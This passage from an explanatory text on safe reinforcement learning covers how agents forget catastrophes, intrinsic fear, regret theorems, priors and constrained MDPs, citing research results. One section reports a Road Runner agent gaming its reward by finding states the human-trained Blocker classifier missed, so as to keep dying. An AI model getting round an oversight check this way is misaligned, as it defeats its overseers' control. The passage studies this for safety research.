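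The main measures would be the share of runs with at least one entry, the number of re-entries, the total unclipped loss over all of training, and how often the agent found the prize in the other version. At each entry, the researchers should also record whether the agent would have chosen the same action without its bonus or random draw. This would separate re-entries caused by exploration from those caused by a value estimate that did not yet fully reflect the penalty.

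If researchers try hundreds of settings and publish only the safest, they leave out the catastrophes that occurred under the others. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, in environments separate from those used for the comparison, and researchers should report every entry into a catastrophic state during those trials. If value-uncertainty methods still re-entered catastrophic states less often under these conditions, the kind of uncertainty they track would be a plausible reason. If the gap disappeared once every method received the full penalty, the advantage would have come from the penalty.

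## Why do trained agents return to catastrophes they have already met?

An agent can return to a catastrophe even when it has no exploration bonus and has received the full penalty. Once the agent learns to avoid the danger, its recent experience contains no new examples of it, and further training can make the agent forget to avoid it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which happens when a neural network trains on new data and loses what it learned from old data. "Catastrophic" describes how much the network forgets, so the term also covers the loss of skills unrelated to danger.

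### How a replay buffer loses its catastrophes

DQN and many later algorithms keep a replay buffer, a fixed-size store of the agent's latest experiences. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. At each update, the algorithm draws a random batch of records and adjusts the network's weights so that its value estimates fit them better. Once the buffer is full, each new record replaces the oldest one.

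Suppose the buffer holds a million records, and the agent suffers 1,000 catastrophes early in training. While the records of these catastrophes remain, a batch of 32 contains one about once every 31 updates. The estimated value of the dangerous actions falls, so the agent avoids them and adds only safe records. A million steps after the last catastrophe, all the catastrophe records have been replaced. The network's weights keep changing as it learns other things, which also changes its estimates for the dangerous actions, and no record remains to correct them. If one of these estimates rises above the estimates for the other actions, the agent takes that dangerous action, suffers the catastrophe and starts the cycle again.

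A table of values doesn't forget in this way. At the junction, it has one entry for each door, and opening the known door changes only that door's entry. The other entry stays at −99 however long the agent avoids the bad door. A network, by contrast, generalises. In the earlier machine, each of the two switches gives a reward of 1 alone, but together they give −99. A network can learn all three values from records of all three cases. Once the records of the combination are gone, a network that adds the two effects and predicts 2 for the combination fits the remaining data just as well.

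A larger buffer only delays the problem. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018) that even keeping every record doesn't solve it. If an agent has met 1,000 catastrophes in a billion steps, they make up one record in a million, so a batch of 32 includes one only about once every 31,000 updates.

Increasing the penalty alone doesn't solve the problem either, because the penalty affects the network only through the records that contain it. A larger penalty may push the estimate lower at first, so it takes longer to drift back up. But once those records are gone, the penalty no longer affects training, whatever its size.

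### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small task called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of s at every step, so the reward increases with height. Each action moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. Going past either end is fatal and ends the episode. A simple policy solves the task by moving right below a certain height and left above it. DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with more training it settled on always going right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 steps. DQN also kept failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole.

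To keep agents from returning to catastrophes, intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, that estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within k steps of state s. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. It trains the fear model on batches drawn equally from the two buffers. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep all the danger states, which still fill half of every batch after a million safe steps.

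DQN normally moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′). Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from this target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′),

where λ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used k = 5 and λ = 40. Moving to a state with F = 0.5 therefore carries a penalty of 20, while no step pays more than 1. The agent receives this penalty as it approaches the edge, so it doesn't need another fall to relearn the danger.

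Changing the target could also make the agent avoid good states. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then the best policy under the fear penalty loses at most λε in average reward per step. When ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 for λ = 0.5 and 0.4 for λ = 40. With λ = 40, the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.025, because average reward can't fall by more than 1. The bound is therefore weak when the best rewards are very close to danger, as in their example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. It also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

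In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, intrinsic fear also worked far better than plain DQN, but the warning had to come early enough. On some runs with a small k, the fear model reacted only five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer prevent it, so the researchers raised k to 20.

The results on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less. In Freeway, it learned rapidly while plain DQN never scored a point. This suggests that the extra guidance helped, but not that it prevented forgetting, because plain DQN never had a good policy to forget. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent accepted deaths in exchange for points.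 The penalty may have been too small to prevent this, since λ was only 0.5 in these games.

They also tried replaying catastrophic states more often without a fear model, but this did no better than DQN. They concluded that the agent needs a warning in the states near a catastrophe as well as a memory of the catastrophe.

### A human who blocks the action

With intrinsic fear, a network that keeps changing still makes the final choice of action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it replaced the human for the rest of training. The Blocker was not trained on the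 agent's later experience, so it could not forget the danger when the agent did.

The researchers chose which outcomes to call catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defences in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agent still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

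For comparison, other agents received a penalty for each catastrophe but had no Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never benefit an agent. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games.

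One possible explanation was chance, because A3C, the learning algorithm used in Pong, samples its actions from a probability distribution. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophic action that the Blocker then stopped. They switched the randomness and the learning on and off separately. The table shows attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning rate set to zero |
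|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not lower the catastrophe rate while the agent was still learning. It fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which is strong evidence that forgetting was the cause. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing the network is therefore safe only when this probability is low, and a frozen agent can't learn anything new.

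Blocking takes a great deal of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. A new agent attempts catastrophes often, so examples come quickly. An agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

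Besides forgetting, agents can return to a catastrophe because it increases their reward. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to a corner and waited there for its pursuer, in a position that the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A fixed classifier can't forget, but an agent that gains reward from a catastrophe can keep searching for cases the classifier misses.

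### Forgetting in newer experiments

Recent work has compared when agents forget a skill with what remains in their replay buffer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, and Drama, which learns a model of its environment, both lost the first skill soon after the first switch. SAC, with a replay buffer of a million records, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when half of the records from the first task had left the buffer. The agents forgot because the researchers changed the task, rather than because they had learned to avoid a danger, but the timing fits the same mechanism.

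Nolle and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Without EWC, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.90 by the end of training. With EWC at the best settings they tried, the rate still fell by 0.76.

Agents can also forget a safety rule that never changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated the sequence. The arm had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug throughout. When trained with CPO, an algorithm that learns under a cost constraint, the arm tipped the mug more when the task changed from the tap to the button. It did so again when the button task returned, although it had already practised that task for two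 million steps.

Coursey and colleagues' remedy, Safe EWC, combines weight protection with a penalty in the reward. It avoided these spikes but completed only 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. An arm that completes few tasks has fewer chances to knock over a mug, so this comparison overstates Safe EWC's safety. Tests on two walking robots with a speed limit provide better evidence. In these tests, Safe EWC earned about as much reward as CPO and had lower total safety costs (393 versus 496 for one robot, and 312 versus 886 for the other). Weight protection without the penalty did little to improve safety.

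Repeated violations can also happen because the agent underestimates costs, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. An agent that looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. In the paper's tests of two established algorithms, cost estimates were consistently too low. An agent with this bias may return to a danger that is still in its training data.

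### Which dangers to remember

Gao and colleagues add a memory of unsafe states and raise the estimated cost of any state that resembles one. To stay relevant to current behaviour, the memory holds only unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited. This can correct underestimates in places the agent still visits, but dangers it has avoided for a while drop out of the memory. The agents in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) also discard records from older policies. They learn to predict how many steps separate them from danger, and they were safer during learning than agents without the prediction. That comparison does not test whether they remember dangers they have long avoided.

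A protected buffer keeps examples of past failures in an agent's training data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a separate network to predict whether a four-legged robot would fall within the next half second. When the prediction worsens, the system adjusts the robot's action. They stored safe and unsafe records in separate buffers and included a fixed share of both in each training batch, because falls become rare as the policy improves and the network could otherwise get worse at predicting them. Lipton and colleagues used a similar design. In simulation, the robot completed more runs under disturbances than robots using either of two other methods. Ju and colleagues varied how far ahead the network predicted, but their main experiments did not test the protected buffer separately,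 so its contribution is unknown.

*Of Mice and Machines*, by Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), tests the memory more directly. They compared real mice with simulated learning agents in an arena where a robot chased them and gave them a puff of air when it caught them. The mice avoided the robot after a single puff, while the agents typically needed several. Prioritized replay, a common method that repeats the most informative records more often, sped up learning but hardly changed the agents' behaviour. When the researchers multiplied the penalty in stored records by 200, the agents took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, as mice do. A larger penalty can therefore change behaviour while records of it remain in memory. In a separate short test, the agents learned best when bad experiences made up half of each batch. Neither test measured whether agents went back to the robot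 after a long period of avoiding it.

### Fear and curiosity in driving

In the methods described earlier, curiosity draws an agent towards the unfamiliar. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use it to make a driving agent more cautious. Their system, SAGE, computes a fear signal

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂,

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the uncertainty of a learned model, and β sets the balance between them. Curiosity is the model's error in predicting the next state. An expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold, and higher curiosity lowers that threshold. If the threshold runs from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, a fear of 0.4 leaves the agent in control on a familiar road but brings in the expert on a very unfamiliar one. The agent then learns from the expert's actions.

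Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, after altering it to make the other vehicles more dangerous. In scenarios outside the training set, SAGE collided in 13.2 per cent of cases, compared with 43.8 per cent for SAC and 29.0 per cent for FNI-RL, an earlier method with a fear signal. *Brain-SAD* (2026), another driving study, criticises FNI-RL because its fear signal depends on the current state rather than on what the chosen action will lead to. In a further test, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. A standard agent still sometimes hit the pedestrian after extended training, despite having experienced the accident repeatedly.

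These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fear and curiosity, because SAGE also had an expert to learn from. They also don't separate forgetting from other causes of collisions. The signals are open to the noisy-TV problem, because σ̂, like prediction error, includes randomness in the traffic. In SAGE, this problem wastes the expert's time on unnecessary takeovers but doesn't draw the agent back towards the hazard.

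SAGE also uses a penalty, and Hu and colleagues calculate how large it must be for every path to a collision to be worth less than every safe path. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, and ignoring the fear term, the penalty must be about 11 if a collision becomes unavoidable ten steps before it happens, and about 173 if it becomes unavoidable 100 steps before. A large enough penalty makes safety the best choice for an agent with accurate values, but the network still has to retain those values. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal can also fail when sensors malfunction or a situation is highly unusual, and they do not present SAGE as a guarantee of safety.

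## Can any agent learn without risking catastrophe?

A better memory can keep an agent from repeating a catastrophe, but it can't prevent the first one. At the junction without a reset, an agent that enters the trap can never leave, so it would have to avoid the trap without ever having seen what is behind the door. Several theorems show that no agent can guarantee both that it will avoid unseen traps and that it will find the best reward its environment offers.

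### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use the Heaven or Hell problem to illustrate the difficulty. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, an agent that guesses at random has an expected regret of T/2 after T steps. No other rule does better in both possible worlds.

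An agent can't guarantee low regret even when it has a safe alternative. Suppose the known door at a junction gives a reward of 1 per step, and the unknown door leads permanently to a room that gives either 2 per step or nothing. If the agent opens the unknown door after t of its T steps, its regret is t if the room is good and T − t if the room is a trap. These add up to T whatever t is, even if the agent picks t at random or never opens the door, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the two cases.

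Average regret can approach zero while catastrophes continue. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets a stricter goal, that the total probability of catastrophe should approach zero. For example, if the probability of catastrophe at step t is 1/(t + 1), the average over 10,000 steps is less than 0.1 per cent, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is only 1 in 10,001.

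### An agent that tries everything

The Heaven or Hell problem concerns a single choice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) instead studies an agent that acts indefinitely without resets and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent can face any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, so the rules may change over time or depend on everything that has happened so far.

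They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history h of actions and observations grows. Here V^π(h) is the value of the agent's policy π from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(h) is the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. As noted earlier, even an agent in a trap can meet such a standard. What makes this one demanding is that the agent must meet it in every computable environment.

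The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, under which no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often.

Suppose an agent keeps returning to a lever but only ever pulls it ten times. A second environment is identical until the eleventh pull, after which every reward is 1. The agent never makes that pull, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, pulling the lever would always be worth 1, while the agent's own policy stays below 1 by some margin, so the agent fails the standard there. The same argument works for any finite number of pulls, so an agent that meets the standard must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues prove this for every computable plan of any fixed length, in every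 recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those plans may destroy the agent. If each attempt at one of them has at least probability ε of doing so, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts. So, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that such opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second situation incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities. That word may be too strong, since destruction also becomes inaccessible if someone fences off the hazard or if the risk of each attempt keeps shrinking towards zero.

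Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in recoverable environments fall into traps in environments that have them. The new result is stronger: even asymptotic optimality, a standard that forgives past mistakes, leads to destruction or incapacity. A slightly weaker version of the result covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, including one that uses Thompson sampling. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such possibilities.

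Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The three agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, avoided the traps. Cohen and colleagues report the average reward over 20 runs but not how many runs ended in a trap.

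The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent with narrower hypotheses could rule out that the eleventh pull of a lever brings paradise. If it knew that each door always gives the same result, it would learn that result in one visit and have no reason to explore the door again. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such an agent must keep returning to danger.

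Narrower hypotheses help less with preventing the agent's first entry into a trap. The Heaven or Hell problem, for example, has only two possible worlds, both with simple, fixed rules. To avoid the first entry, the agent needs hypotheses that connect the untried action with something it has already observed, such as a warning sign that appears only near traps.

### How often a good learner must go back

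When a reset makes mistakes recoverable and results are noisy, a good learner has a reason to go back, because a few bad results may have been bad luck. Lai and Robbins worked out in 1985 how many returns this requires in bandit problems, and later researchers extended their result. It applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T (such as T^0.1) on every problem in some class. If N is the number of times such a learner tries a worse option, then for large T

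E[N] is at least about ln T / K.

K measures how quickly an agent can learn from the worse option's results that it isn't the best one. It is the smallest value of KL(ν, ν′), where ν is the option's true reward distribution and ν′ is any distribution in the class with a higher average than the best option's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence against ν′ that one result from ν provides.

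*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short proof that compares the true problem with one in which the worse option has the distribution ν′ and is therefore the best. A good learner must choose that option rarely in the true problem and nearly always in the other. It can distinguish the two problems only by the option's own results, and N results provide evidence of about N × K. Abandoning the best option adds regret proportional to T, so the learner must keep the probability of that mistake to about 1/T. That level of confidence requires evidence of about ln T, so N must be at least about ln T / K.

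At the junction, where one door is 100 better than the other, K depends on how much noise the agent must allow for. If the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, K = 100²/(2σ²). If the agent doesn't know σ, *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances* (Cowan, Honda and Katehakis, 2015) gives K = ½ ln(1 + 100²/σ²). For options with only two possible results, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a formula based on the probabilities of those results. The table applies these formulas with T = 1,000,000. Its last row is for the earlier door with a rare catastrophe. That door's average is only 1.02 below the known door's.

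| What the agent knows about the bad door's results | K | ln T / K |
|---|---|---|
| They are always the same | infinite | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ known to be 1 | 5,000 | 0.003 |
| Gaussian noise, σ known to be 100 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Gaussian noise, σ unknown (in fact 1) | 4.6 | 3 |
| Either 2 or −99, probabilities unknown (in fact −99 in 2 per cent of openings) | 0.004 | 3,400 |

A figure below 1 means one try is enough in practice. When σ is known, a rule that achieves the best possible rate adds σ√(2 ln t/n) to an option's average at step t, after n tries. With σ = 1 and one result of −99, the agent would not try that option again until about step e⁵⁰⁰⁰. With σ = 100, the agent opens the door 28 times, as it did under the UCB rule in the earlier example. When σ is unknown, one result isn't enough to estimate how much results vary, so Cowan and colleagues' algorithm tries every option three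 times before comparing them. For the door with a rare catastrophe, 3,400 openings lead to about 69 catastrophes.

These figures describe long-run growth, so they aren't strict minimums for a run of a million steps. Garivier and colleagues show that regret at first grows almost in proportion to time, and that the logarithmic phase may start too late to matter in practice. Still, *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) proves that well-designed algorithms achieve the rate of ln T / K, so no general bound could be higher.

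The bound disappears if no distribution in the class could beat the known option. If the agent knows that no door's reward can exceed 1, it has no reason to open the unknown door even once. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) notes that the bound becomes infinite if the agent can't rule out any reward distribution. A bad door might give a reward of a trillion once in a billion openings, which would add 1,000 to its average. Even thousands of results of −99 would be almost no evidence against this.

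### When one try costs too much

The number of tries matters less when a single one can cause an unlimited loss. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study an agent that receives an input x, a point in space, in each round. It can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit by following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. The policy works well at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

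The first result shows why an agent should check the input before deciding whether to commit. Suppose committing pays 1 − L‖x‖, and extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance ‖x‖ is infinite. For example, the distance might exceed d with probability 1/d for every d above 1. An agent that commits in the first round whatever the input has a regret of at least L‖x‖ − 1 in that round, which has an infinite average. In this example, every loss is finite and half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2, so the infinite average comes from rare, enormous losses. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds beforehand doesn't help.

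The second result shows that caution can't always prevent large regret. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is also the number of rounds. In one world, committing always pays 1. In the other, it pays 1 − L‖x‖ = 1 − LT. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits. If both are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, and one that never commits has an expected regret of T/2. Either way, regret grows at least linearly with T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the agent must either risk losing 999 in a single round or give up a possible gain of 1,000 over all the rounds.

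This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an option to do nothing. The proof requires inputs that become less familiar as T grows. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret of a cautious algorithm in the same paper approaches zero.

### Hoping for unreachable states

Optimistic algorithms can fail even where nothing is dangerous, if the agent's list of possible states includes some it can never reach. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in the first state, and neither of its two actions there ever leads to the second.

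Suppose the two actions give rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. After n failed attempts to reach the second state with one of them, the agent can conclude that the probability of success is probably below 3/n, but not that it is zero. An optimistic agent assumes that the second state gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it judges actions by long-run average reward, it values any action that might lead there at 1, however long the wait. So it picks the action that seems more likely to lead there and ignores the difference in immediate reward. If it ends up trying both equally often, it loses an average of 0.4 per step forever.

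If an agent is reset after each catastrophe, the same hope could make it return to a bad door indefinitely, because the next opening might lead to paradise, losing 100 units of reward each time.

Ortner argues that optimism works only if experience can refute it. Discounting makes this possible because a large but distant reward is then worth less than ordinary reward now. With γ = 0.99, sacrificing 0.8 in reward per step is justified only if the probability of success is above about 8 per cent. After about 36 failures with the worse action, the agent would stop trying to reach the second state that way. Ortner notes the drawback that an agent may always give up one step too early.

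Unreachable states are common in practice. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of Mountain Car, where a table of all positions and speeds includes combinations that the car can't physically reach. When such states are included, optimistic algorithms in the UCRL family, such as UCRL2, can suffer regret that grows in proportion to T.

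The TUCRL algorithm achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, without being told which states are reachable. The paper that introduces it also proves that, when some states may be unreachable, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first going through a phase of linear regret, which can be exponentially long in the parameters of the environment. TUCRL assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so it handles unreachable states but not traps.

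### Weighing the odds

The results so far concern agents that must do well in every environment in some class. A Bayes-optimal agent instead gives each possible environment a prior probability and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it would learn along the way. This goal is well defined even when some environments contain traps.

Suppose the agent believes that an untried door is catastrophic with probability q and otherwise good. If this is its only chance to open the door, it does so only if

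(1 − q) × gain > q × loss,

which is the same as q < gain/(gain + loss). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 10,000, roughly what a trap costs over 10,000 steps at the junction, the limit is 100/10,100, or just under 1 per cent.

A reset raises that limit. Suppose the agent has 10,000 visits left, each door always gives the same reward, and the unknown door's reward is either 2 or −99. If it is 2, the agent gains about 10,000 by switching to that door. If it is −99, the agent loses 100 once and never goes back. The agent should therefore open the unknown door unless it is more than about 99 per cent sure that the reward is −99.

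A Bayes-optimal agent may still take a large total risk. If it faces 100 separate doors, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe (q) and the same gain and loss, it should keep opening them as long as it survives. Its total chance of catastrophe is then 39 per cent.

The "curiosity killed the cat" theorem does not apply to such an agent because it can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to the change never happening. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0, however, the probability that the reward will never change rises to about 99 per cent. A later test is then worth at most 0.455, so the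 agent stops testing. If the change comes at step 200, the agent misses it, but stopping was still reasonable given the evidence it had.

In the regret theorems, whether a choice counts as a trap depends on how the agent describes its uncertainty. Suppose door A leads to heaven with probability 0.8 and door B with probability 0.6, and each otherwise leads to hell. If the outcomes are pure chance, choosing A is optimal and has no expected regret. If the layout is fixed but unknown, there is a 12 per cent chance that A leads to hell and B to heaven, in which case the regret from choosing A grows in proportion to T. A Bayes-optimal agent picks A in both cases.

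### Where the probabilities come from

This approach depends heavily on the prior. An agent that puts q at 5 per cent in the first example never opens the door, even if there is a prize behind it. As long as the door stays closed, the agent gets no evidence that could change its estimate.

The problem is especially severe for AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow any chosen computable policy. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that environment has about 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI expects any deviation to be worth less than 0.01, so it obeys as long as it expects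 the policy to be worth more. Obeying never produces evidence against the threat, so AIXI's belief in it never weakens.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may never learn to act optimally. In pure prediction, by contrast, such a prior causes only a limited number of extra errors.

A prior can also make an agent too bold. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested this with two options that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying option also had a small chance of giving −1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the catastrophe rate was 4 per cent for a Bayesian agent that knew this and 65 per cent for one that believed only 1 per cent were risky. Thompson sampling hardly helped the mistaken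 agent. Only a catastrophe could reveal that a world was risky, so safe results made that agent more confident that its world was safe.

Aryal and colleagues also tested an infra-Bayesian agent, which chose the option with the best worst case without assigning a probability to the world being risky. It matched a Bayesian agent with the correct prior when most worlds were risky. When only 1 per cent were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes and a median regret of 39.6, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 1.5 per cent and a median regret of 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need an accurate probability, but it gave up most of the benefit of the better option.

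### The cost of computing the best policy

Even with a good prior, finding the Bayes-optimal policy can take too much computation. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and sets each switch it passes to up or down. One of several equally likely rules applies, but the agent doesn't know which. Each rule lists positions for a few of the switches, such as "switch 2 up or switch 5 down". As soon as the agent sets a switch to a position listed in the true rule, it moves to a room where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it reaches the end of the corridor without doing so, it falls into a trap.

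While in the corridor, the agent learns only that it has not yet satisfied the true rule. Its policy therefore amounts to one list of switch positions, and its chance of success is the share of rules that list satisfies. Deciding whether some list satisfies every rule is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is hard even though each possible environment is simple and has no randomness. With resets, the agent could try different lists until one worked and then keep using it.

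Thompson sampling needs much less computation than Bayes-optimal planning because it plans for only one possible environment at a time, but it is a poor substitute when there are traps. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a door leads to a trap. Each time it draws an environment from its beliefs, it has a 10 per cent chance of drawing one where the door hides a prize, and then it opens the door. Its beliefs don't change while the door stays closed, so the chance that it has opened the door reaches 99 per cent after 44 draws. If the prize is a gain of 100 and the trap a loss of 10,000, a Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would never open the door.

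## What does a limit on expected cost guarantee?

If an agent can't learn without some risk, its designer can still limit how much risk it takes. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the environment returns a safety cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

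maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. They discount both totals, but the examples below simply add up the costs of one episode.

The expected cost is an average over all the episodes a policy might produce. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. A limit of 0.01 then allows one episode in a hundred to end in catastrophe. An agent that stays at this limit for 10,000 episodes causes about 100 catastrophes without violating the constraint.

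A lower limit allows fewer catastrophes but is harder to check. It takes about 300 episodes without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that a policy's risk is below 1 per cent. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about three million.

Unlike a cost limit, a fixed penalty in the reward doesn't cap the total risk. If a risky action gains 10 and a catastrophe carries a penalty of 1,000, the action is worth taking whenever the risk is below 1 per cent. Small risks can therefore add up, as they did for the Bayes-optimal agent with 100 doors. Under a cost limit of 0.01, an agent could take only two risks of 0.5 per cent in each episode.

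The right penalty is also hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost when it was outside a safe area narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred huge costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight, λ, while the agent learns. The agent maximises

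J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

and after each policy update the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The penalty therefore grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

The agent usually has to exceed the limit before the penalty becomes large enough to stop it. Suppose a risky policy earns 10 more per episode than a safe one but has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the limit d is 0.01. The agent prefers the risky policy until the penalty λ reaches 10/0.05 = 200. If λ starts at 0 and the step size α is 1, λ rises by 0.04 per episode, so reaching 200 takes 5,000 episodes and about 250 catastrophes.

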